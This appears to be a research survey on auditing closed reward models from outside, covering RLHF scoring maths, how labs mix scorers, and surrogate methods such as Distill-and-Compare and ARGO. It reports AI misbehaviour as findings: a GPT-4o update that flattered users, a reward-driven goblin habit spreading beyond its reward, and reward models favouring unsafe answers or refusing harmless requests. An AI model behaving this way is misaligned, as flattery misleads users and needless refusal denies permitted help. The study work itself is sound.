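# Auditing closed reward models from outside: released scores, probes and surrogates

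## What a reward model does and what outsiders can see of it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and produces a score estimating how much people would like the response. AI companies use these scores in the later stages of building a chatbot. A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Users never deal with the reward model directly, but it affects how readily a chatbot agrees with them, how long its answers are and what it refuses to do.

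The leading companies keep their reward models closed, releasing neither the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) nor the training data. Academics, regulators and journalists who want to know which behaviour a company rewarded have to work from whatever else is public.

### From preference pairs to scores

Developers train reward models on preference pairs. Each pair is two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer writes guidelines on what makes an answer good and crowdworkers interpret those guidelines as they choose between answers. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, discusses reward models that learn from millions of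 human judgments.

A preference pair shows which answer won but gives no score to either, so developers need a rule that connects wins with scores. They usually take the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

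Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers the first. During training, the software computes a loss for each pair, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's recorded choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.70 if they preferred the second. The software then adjusts the scores across all the pairs at once to make the total loss as small as possible.

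Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 10.5, and the probability is still 0.82. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the fit, so a score of 7 for an answer about tax and a score of 3 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. Doubling the scores does change the probability, raising it to 0.95, because the gap widens to 3.0. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from a single score from a closed reward model, but two scores for the same prompt show which answer the model rates higher.

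### The training objective

Two more terms come in here. The baseline is the language model as it was before training against the reward, and the policy is the language model that comes out of that training and that users talk to. In its textbook form, the training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

The averages run over many prompts and the policy's answers to them. The term log π(y|x) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and log π₀(y|x) is the same for the baseline. The second part of the objective is a penalty for drifting away from the baseline, and β sets its strength. If an answer with a score of 2.0 has become about 148 times as likely under the policy as it was under the baseline, the two log-probabilities differ by 5. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5,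 which reduces the answer's value from 2.0 to 1.5.

Developers use the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without it, the policy can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also makes auditing harder, because a chatbot's slight lean towards flattery may come from a weak reward for flattery or from a strong one whose effect was limited by a large β. The objective has an exact solution, which some researchers invert to estimate the reward from the policy's probabilities.

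Nvidia and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, now both use the algorithm group relative policy optimisation. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm rates each against the rest of its group. Here too, adding a constant to every score in the group doesn't change the ratings.

### Reward models, judges and automatic checks

A score used in training need not come from a reward model, so we use the wider term "scorer" for any system that scores or ranks answers.

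The simplest scorer is an automatic check, such as a unit test that runs code and confirms that it gives the right output. Training with such a check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function. A correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero. Anyone with the check's code can read exactly what it rewards. But the method works only where software can verify an answer, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot.

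For open-ended tasks, developers can instead have a language model judge answers against a list of written criteria, called a rubric. The judge assesses each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Sodhi and colleagues compare this method with trained reward models. A rubric is explicit and easy to change, but developers calibrate it against only a small set of human preferences. A trained reward model draws on far more human data, but it also picks up the biases and labelling errors in that data. An auditor needs to know which model the company used as the judge as well as the rubric, because a different model may apply the same criteria differently.

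Reward models and judges have recently become more alike. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, as a judge would, but its developers have trained it to match recorded preferences. Nvidia describes one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report for one of its open language models. This reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers, writes about the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. Nvidia trained it by penalising the difference between these scores and human ratings. The version for the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also follows written principles, which Nvidia uses to steer behaviour on matters such as safety.

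A scorer of this type always takes two answers together, so the score it gives one can depend on the other. An auditor therefore has to know which answers the company compared with each other.

Developers who use direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy directly on preference pairs, without building a separate reward model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) still counts DPO-based models among the 26 reward models it tests, because the trained policy has an implicit reward that researchers can calculate.

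### How companies combine them

Companies now mostly use several of these scorers together, so "the reward" is often a mixture. Nvidia has documented its mixture in unusual detail. When training Nemotron 3 Nano, it ran up to 50 unit tests on each coding answer. When a task called for structured data, an answer earned a reward if it matched the required format exactly, regardless of its content. In simulated office and banking tasks, software compared the final state of a database with the correct one. A language model judged whether answers followed subtle instructions over several turns of conversation.

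Between two rounds of this training, Nvidia ran an RLHF stage with the generative reward model. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the reward model, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a ring, compared each one only with its two neighbours, and averaged its two scores. It then adjusted for length, so that the shortest answer in a group gained half a point relative to the longest. The same rule applied separately to the reasoning that the policy writes before it answers. The shortest answer and the answer with the shortest reasoning could each gain another half point if their quality scores were among the best in the group. Together, these adjustments could be worth two points, on top of helpfulness scores that run from 1 to 5. Someone who had the reward model but not this formula would not know about them.

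*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models for its V4 models, so there is no separate reward model for outsiders to request. Rules and test cases handle the tasks that software can check. For the rest, DeepSeek wrote rubric-guided training data and trained the policy itself to answer and to judge at the same time. Length penalties differ between the model's reasoning modes. DeepSeek used these rewards to train a set of specialist models, each for its own domain, and then trained the final model to imitate them.

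Other companies publish less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that such practices are often only partly documented. OpenAI confirms in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT with reward signals from a variety of sources, and that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the result. It names some of the considerations, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but does not give the weights.

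### What an audit may be about

With a mixture like this, an outside audit can be after quite different things:

- **The scorer's judgments.** Which of two answers does a particular reward model score higher, and why?
- **The whole objective.** What do all the signals reward once the company has weighted them, adjusted for length and subtracted the drift penalty?
- **The policy's behaviour.** What does the finished chatbot do when people use it?

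Several documented cases show why an answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. If so, an auditor who examined only the primary signal would probably have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault came from combining the changes.

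A model can learn a habit from a reward and show it where that reward was never applied. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, yet during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. An outsider who counted goblin mentions in ordinary conversations might well have wrongly concluded that OpenAI rewarded them there.

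Both accounts come from OpenAI, which alone holds the signals, so nobody outside can check the explanations. Nvidia's report describes a case with more public detail. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano scored only the final answers, not the reasoning before them, but the reasoning still grew rapidly longer during training, so Nvidia added its length terms. Longer reasoning presumably helped the policy write answers that scored better. The reward model itself had no preference for long reasoning, so studying its judgments would not have revealed one.

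Inferring a reward from behaviour can also go wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known experiment in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stays there, the goals of reaching the coin and running to the right produce the same behaviour.

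### What is in the open

Some major labs have openly released reward models. NVIDIA released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward in October 2024, having used it to train a chat model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, included a reward model in its Tülu 3 release a month later. Christian and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". The ten models in their study came from a public leaderboard, where smaller developers had posted them.

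Nvidia has since gone further and released the reward models it used to train the Nemotron 3 family. The hosting company FriendliAI carries copies of Nvidia's model cards, the short documents that accompany a release. One is for the Nemotron 3 Nano reward model. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) dates the release of the Nemotron 3 Super reward model to 11 March 2026, and another card from FriendliAI (2026) dates the release of the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model to 4 June 2026. The claim still holds in a narrower but important form, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the reward models behind their current chatbots. Researchers can use the Nvidia releases for practice by trying an audit method on a Nemotron policy as if its reward model were closed, then looking at the reward model to see whether the method got it right.

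For the closed models, outsiders have to rely on other material. Published statements include descriptions of training and declarations of intent, such as Anthropic's constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Scores on a fixed set cover only answers that somebody else picked. Query access is better because auditors can submit their own inputs and see the scores. The remaining items in the table concern the policy and the baseline, from which an auditor can only infer the reward.

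| What an outsider may hold | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | DeepSeek-V4 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statements about the reward | OpenAI: posts on its reward signals, and rubrics that imitate two of its reward models. Anthropic: a constitution for Claude. Google: general descriptions in technical reports | Kinds of scorer, in the technical report | Kinds of scorer, and for Nano the reward formula |
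| Preference data | None for current models | None public | Largely public datasets |
| Scores on a fixed set | None for current models | None public | Anyone can compute them |
| Query access to the reward model | None | No separate reward model; anyone can prompt the open model to judge | Yes, with open weights |
| Policy text | Yes, through apps and programming interfaces | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities from the policy | OpenAI: some models, with limits. Anthropic: none. Google: the likeliest words, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes, from the open weights | Yes, from the open weights |
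| A baseline | None | No single one, because the final model imitates several specialists | For Nano, a base model from before all fine-tuning |

Open weights settle several rows of the table at once, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read every log-probability. DeepSeek provides its weights under the permissive MIT licence. The baseline, meaning the model just before reinforcement learning, is harder to get, even from Nvidia. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano as a base model and in its final form, but it fine-tuned the base model on more than 18 million examples before reinforcement learning began. Comparing the two released versions therefore mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of those examples.

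Only some closed models expose log-probabilities to users. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of how well open models can stand in for closed ones, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they expose no log-probabilities. The study's method takes the difference between the log-probabilities of two rival words, such as "True" and "False", at the same point in a text, so it needs the log-probability of the word the model did not choose as well as the one it did.

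Their statement is slightly too broad for the GPT-5 family. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, users can get log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 if they turn its reasoning off, while the original GPT-5 and its smaller versions return an error. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the words the models produced, but the server failed when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Chlenski and colleagues' method needs these alternatives.

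OpenAI's newer models may give auditors even less access to log-probabilities. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) or the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI, *Model guidance*), but they can in the faster GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI applies the rule it used for GPT-5.2, auditors can get log-probabilities from Terra but not from the two stronger models.

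## Learning a scorer's rules from scores already released

Suppose an auditor cannot submit answers to a closed reward model but has a set of answers with the scores it gave them. A company might publish such a set, or a court might order its release. The auditor can use the set to train a surrogate, a model to study in place of the closed one. A neural network might imitate the scores closely, but it would be as hard to read as the original. Auditors who want to know the rules need a readable surrogate, which expresses them as feature weights or written criteria. Its usefulness depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the closed model's judgments, including mistakes.

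OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released no such scores for their current reward models. The most complete demonstration of the approach is on the risk scores that courts, police forces and lenders use to predict how people will behave.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assumed an auditor who knows each person's risk score, some or all of the facts that went into it, and what the person went on to do. The auditor first fits a readable surrogate to the scores. Tan and colleagues used an additive model, which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

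score = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(number of earlier offences) + …

The software learns the shape of each curve from the data. Anyone can plot the curves and see, for example, how much being 19 raises the score. The model can also include terms for pairs of features, such as age and sex together.

Next the auditor trains a second model of the same form, on the same people and features, to predict what actually happened. Tan and colleagues call this the outcome model. Because both models are additive, the auditor can subtract one model's curves from the other's. There is no obvious way to do that with two neural networks.

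The subtraction makes sense only if scores and outcomes are on one scale, so the auditor has to calibrate the scores before fitting the surrogate. The Chicago Police Department's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting shows why. Below about 350, on a scale that runs to 500, a higher score went with hardly any more actual risk, and above that the risk climbed sharply. Tan and colleagues fitted a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome, and trained the surrogate on the converted scores. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance has log-odds of 0.)

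Tan and colleagues then compared the surrogate with the outcome model feature by feature. Where the surrogate's curve lies above the outcome model's, the scorer treats that feature as a worse sign than the outcomes justify. To tell real gaps from noise, they retrained both models on many random splits of the data and computed a 95% confidence interval for each difference.

A scorer may also use facts that the auditor doesn't have. If a risk score depends on employment and the data leave employment out, the surrogate and the outcome model will tend to make errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues test whether the two models' errors are correlated, and take a correlation near zero as a sign that no key input is missing. But the test can only detect an input that both affects the score and helps predict the outcome, so it can miss a scorer's reliance on something irrelevant to the outcome,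 which is often what an auditor is looking for.

Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scorers whose workings were at least partly public. One was a simple formula other researchers had proposed for predicting whether a person stopped under New York's stop-and-frisk programme has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer's main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues scored 126,457 stops with the formula and fitted a surrogate to the results, which correctly assigned weights of 3, 1 and 1 to these features and zero to all others. This was an easy test, since the formula is additive and the data contained every feature the formula uses.

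The Chicago score was a harder case because its formula was not public. The police had released 16 features and said their model used only 8 of them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16, and it put weight on the 8 the police had named and none on the others, which included race and sex. The unused features were informative in the outcome model, so they did not get zero weight in the surrogate merely because they predicted nothing.

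### What the method found about COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and records for several thousand people through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. Tan and colleagues used that data to audit COMPAS.

The surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on how the number of earlier offences affects risk. They also agreed on the effect of age between 20 and 70, but COMPAS rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk when the outcomes put them among the highest. Relative to the outcomes, COMPAS overrated the risk of African Americans and of women, and underrated the risk of white people and of men.

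Some of these gaps are based on little data. Only 3% of the people in the set were between 18 and 20 years old, and 19% were women. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Tan and colleagues point out that historical discrimination against African Americans may have biased the outcome records.

The bigger problem is that the surrogate did not reproduce COMPAS's scores closely. Its typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale. A random forest, which is more flexible, did no better, so the surrogate's additive form did not cause the error. Adding 3,000 more scored people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data did not cause it either. The test for missing inputs gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with at most 0.03 for the other three scorers that Tan and colleagues audited, so COMPAS very probably used facts that ProPublica did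 not have.

That matters most for the finding on race. Tan and colleagues included race in the surrogate because a scorer that isn't given race can still reflect it through correlated features such as income. The surrogate's race curve shows that COMPAS gave different scores to people of different races whose recorded facts were similar. It doesn't show whether COMPAS used race or something missing from the data that differs between races. A regulator might well treat those two rules differently.

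### From risk scores to text

An answer has no later outcome that could prove its score right or wrong, so auditing a reward model in this way requires a substitute, such as expert judgments. Experts choose between the same pairs of answers that the reward model scored, and the auditor fits one model to the scores and another to the experts' choices.

Both models should work on differences between two answers to the same prompt, because a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. The surrogate then has the form

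log-odds that answer 1 wins = w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in correctness) + …

Suppose a surrogate fitted to the reward model's scores adds 0.4 to the log-odds that an answer wins for every 100 extra words, while a model fitted to experts' choices adds 0.1. If two answers differ only in that one is 200 words longer, the longer one has log-odds of 0.8 under the surrogate, or a 69% chance of winning, and 0.2 under the experts' model, or 55%. The scorer therefore rewards length well beyond the experts' slight preference for more detail.

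Calibration matters here too, because the scorer's weights may all be larger than the experts' by the same factor. Suppose the surrogate gives a correct answer a bonus of 2.0 over an incorrect one, and the experts' model gives it 0.5. Then all of the scorer's weights are four times the experts'. In both models it takes 500 extra words to make up for a wrong answer, so the scorer weighs length against correctness just as the experts do, and only its score differences are larger. If both models give correctness 2.0, however, the scorer would have a real bias towards length, because 500 extra words would still offset a wrong answer in the surrogate, while it would take 2,000 in the experts' model.

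Some released ratings could already take the place of the experts' ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset of the same name, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with answer length, so a closed scorer's strong preference for length would stand out against these ratings. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, which makes it very hard to determine by regression which of them drives a score.

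The deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide which features of an answer to measure, whereas a court file already lists age and earlier offences. Two answers also differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a liking for names early in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard preference model favours the first explanation.

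Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option in a pair, then reduced these to a short list of named dimensions. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, the lists captured between 14% and 17% of the variation between options. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions captured 6%. Much of the remaining variation may have no effect on anyone's preferences, but an auditor who starts from a list of plausible features can't know in advance whether it does.

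### Finding the features in preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the features from the data rather than choosing them in advance. They developed the method for released datasets of human preferences. An auditor could apply it to a closed scorer by replacing each annotator's choice with the scorer's.

The method first turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. Another language model applies that description to 300 fresh pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if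 the results don't match its activity. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in its pairs differ in that respect. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets meant to cover a range of human values, received the same instructions, but the answers they compared were generated differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt, and these differ more in substance. An auditor with a closed model's scores for the PRISM answers could therefore learn how it scores refusals but much less about how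 it scores different kinds of advice. A company that selects which scored answers to release also has some control over what the auditor can find.

The preferences expressed in seven datasets often conflicted. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answer that won instead often contained unsafe content. Annotators of Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, marked answers down for complying with violent or illegal requests. They also marked down jokes, which Reddit users favoured.

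Such a correlation doesn't show that the feature caused the choice. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower chance of an answer winning, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the data might penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

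The evidence that the preference carries over is stronger for refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on safety questions with four possible answers. It chose correctly 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2% with no loss elsewhere. So training on the votes identified by the feature had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers.

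The features alone predicted people's choices moderately well. They averaged 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieved about 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. These figures measure how well human choices were predicted, so an auditor would have to measure fidelity to a closed scorer separately.

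The method is also weak at detecting whether a scorer rewards factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. An auditor could use the method to find that a scorer gives higher scores to confident answers, but would need another method to find out whether it still does so when those answers are wrong.

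### Written criteria as the surrogate

A readable surrogate can also take the form of instructions in plain language. The auditor looks for a list of criteria that leads a language model to the same choices as the closed scorer. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked this out for released preference data. In constitutional AI, developers give a language model written principles and let it judge answers by them. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and try to recover principles, in five steps:

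1. A language model reads each preference pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar wording.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the software counts how often the result matches the recorded choice.
5. The software discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect matches.

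Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Each dataset had only 30 pairs, but the recovered principles often closely matched the true ones.

The language model that applies the principles has preferences of its own, which is a problem for every surrogate of this type. The problem appeared on real data from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without any principles as with them, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the principles were right. To see the principles' effect, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices and ran the method again. GPT-4o now agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and 66% when it followed the new principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with those same principles,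 so the surrogate includes the particular model that applies the principles, as well as the principles themselves.

Inverse Constitutional AI can reveal biases that aren't in the annotators' instructions. A rule to prefer overly long answers matched about 57% of the choices on Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) and 58% on PRISM. A rule to prefer numbered lists matched 73% on AlpacaEval and 72% on PRISM, though it applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs in either dataset. Findeis and colleagues warn that different sets of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that a match doesn't show that annotators followed the rule. In a direct comparison, Movva and colleagues' feature method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the unsafe ones on LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

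### ARGO

In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to reward models. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that makes a fixed language-model judge reproduce the reward model's preferences. The quantity to minimise, averaged over many pairs, is

KL( P_RM(y₁ beats y₂), P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | rubric) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of winning, a judge that gives it 60% incurs a penalty of 0.23, and one that gives it 30% incurs 0.79. If the reward model gives it 55%, a judge that gives it 45% incurs only 0.02, even though it picks the other answer. ARGO therefore puts the most weight on pairs where the reward model has a clear preference. The method needs the size of the gap between two scores, so knowing only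 which answer won would not be enough.

In each round of the search, a language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a way of scoring them. The judge applies each rubric to a set of pairs, and the software measures how well the results match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones. Before the next round, a review of what worked and what didn't goes into the language model's instructions.

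Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A), the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (population B). The rubric for A put relevance and usable output ahead of accuracy, and described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also indicated that A's reward model favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and confidently confirmed it, and that it might penalise a refusal to guess. The rubric for B favoured direct answers, short refusals and factual discipline, and penalised claims to have done something impossible, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues see mild sycophancy in A and warn that training on such a signal could repeat the GPT-4o episode.

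They acknowledge that the two populations in the comparison between A and B saw different prompts and answers, so the rubrics may differ because of the material as well as the people.

A third reward model, trained on human raters' comparisons, judged the look of web pages. ARGO's rubric for it gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. Sodhi and colleagues show one pair in which the reward model's own scores confirm the weakness this rubric suggested. It preferred the better-looking page even though that page's buttons were broken.

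Rubrics for population A reached about 76% accuracy on pairs held back from training. When Sodhi and colleagues trained on the users' original choices instead of the reward model's scores, accuracy was about 64%. They think the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which gives the search a cleaner target. That fits older preference datasets, where disagreement between people limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench*. A company's scores would therefore be more useful to an outside auditor than the human choices behind them.

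At 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model still disagree on about one pair in four. Findeis and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o also suggests checking how often the same judge would agree with the reward model without a rubric, because only the improvement over that figure is evidence for the rubric.

The more accurate rubrics were also somewhat harder to interpret. Population B's early rubrics had elaborate rules that capped an answer's total score if, for instance, it contained an invented citation. Later ones gave percentage weights, such as 20% for accuracy. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, so a reader can see which criteria count but not how much each one counts.

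Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built rewards whose weights can be inspected. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separate criteria and had a language model score answers on the 89 that varied most or that they needed for their experiments. They then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum would predict the same model's rankings. From the weights, they found that the fitted reward favoured sycophancy. On questions of helpfulness and harm, two of their three rewards agreed with well-known neural reward models about as often as those models agree with each other, but agreement was lower on other questions. An auditor could fit such weights to a closed scorer's rankings and compare them with weights fitted to experts' rankings, as in Distill-and-Compare.

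Gaebler and colleagues also trained rewards on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the reward built from criteria passed on much less of it. This helps a developer who wants a fairer model, but an auditor who used the same criteria as a surrogate would have seen much less bias than the closed reward model contained.

Some behaviour is also hard to judge from a single answer. Agreement with a user may be flattery or an honest opinion, so Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's opinion from the prompt, generate new answers, and compare them with the original. An auditor who has only a fixed set of answers can't do this unless the set happens to include answers to such altered prompts.

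### What an outsider would need to repeat ARGO

Sodhi and colleagues had access to OpenAI's reward models and private preference data. They published extracts from the rubrics, but outsiders cannot check these against the reward models' scores. To repeat the work, an outside auditor would need pairs of answers to the same prompts, with the closed model's score for every answer. The auditor would also need to keep a separate batch of scored pairs out of the search to test the result, ideally pairs the company did not choose.

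The other requirements are available but take a lot of compute. The auditor needs one language model to train as the rubric writer and another to act as the judge. ARGO ran for about 1,000 steps. If each step tried 16 rubrics on 200 pairs (both numbers are invented for illustration), the judge would have to make 3.2 million comparisons.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a method that needs no training and may suit outsiders better. A language model proposes criteria for one preference pair at a time and revises them after checking whether they lead to the recorded choice. The method then reduces all the criteria to a small set that covers most of their variety. Auditors could try either method today on Nvidia's open reward models.

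### Why leaderboard entries reveal little

Closed scorers appear on public leaderboards, the first of which was RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues at Ai2. It has 2,985 prompts in four main categories, and each prompt has a verified better answer and a worse one. A model wins a pair if it scores the better answer higher. The leaderboard shows the percentage of wins rather than the scores themselves. Lambert and colleagues left the private companies' results out of their paper because nobody else could reproduce them.

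For a closed entry, the public result is a handful of percentages. Wang and colleagues list two entries from the AI company Cohere as they stood in June 2024. The one from March 2024 had an overall score of 87.1, the same as an open model called RLHFlow-Llama 3 8B. Cohere's model scored higher on reasoning and lower on chat, but the scores don't show which qualities in an answer either model rewarded.

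Averages conceal a great deal even within a category. Lambert and colleagues give the detailed safety results of two open models, as the percentage of pairs each got right:

| | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Stable LM 2 12B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety overall | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 89.0 | 95.0 |
| Refusing other unsafe requests (XSTest) | 85.7 | 91.6 |
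| Answering harmless requests with alarming words (XSTest) | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| Refusing requests in the Do-Not-Answer set | 70.6 | 78.7 |

The two models have similar overall figures, but the second scores a refusal above a proper answer in more than four out of ten harmless cases. A chatbot trained on its scores could refuse far too often.

An average score doesn't show which pairs a model got wrong. A model that gets 90 out of 100 pairs right could have failed on any 10, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose those 10. The model might have failed whenever the wrong answer was longer or whenever the wrong answer was more flattering, and it would score 90% in both cases.

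Some closed entries are also not reward models, but chatbots prompted to act as judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the benchmark, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. These scores measure how well the chatbots judge. They do not directly measure the rewards that Google and Anthropic used to train them.

A reward model with a high benchmark score also doesn't reliably train the best chatbot. *RewardBench 2* reports that results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

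Item-by-item results are more useful, because an auditor can check what the failures have in common. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* provides them for 188 scorers on 1,824 items. But most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a zero shows only that the scorer didn't score the right one highest. Without the scores for all four answers, the auditor can't tell which wrong answer scored highest, and so can't fit a surrogate to that choice.

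## Testing a scorer with designed queries

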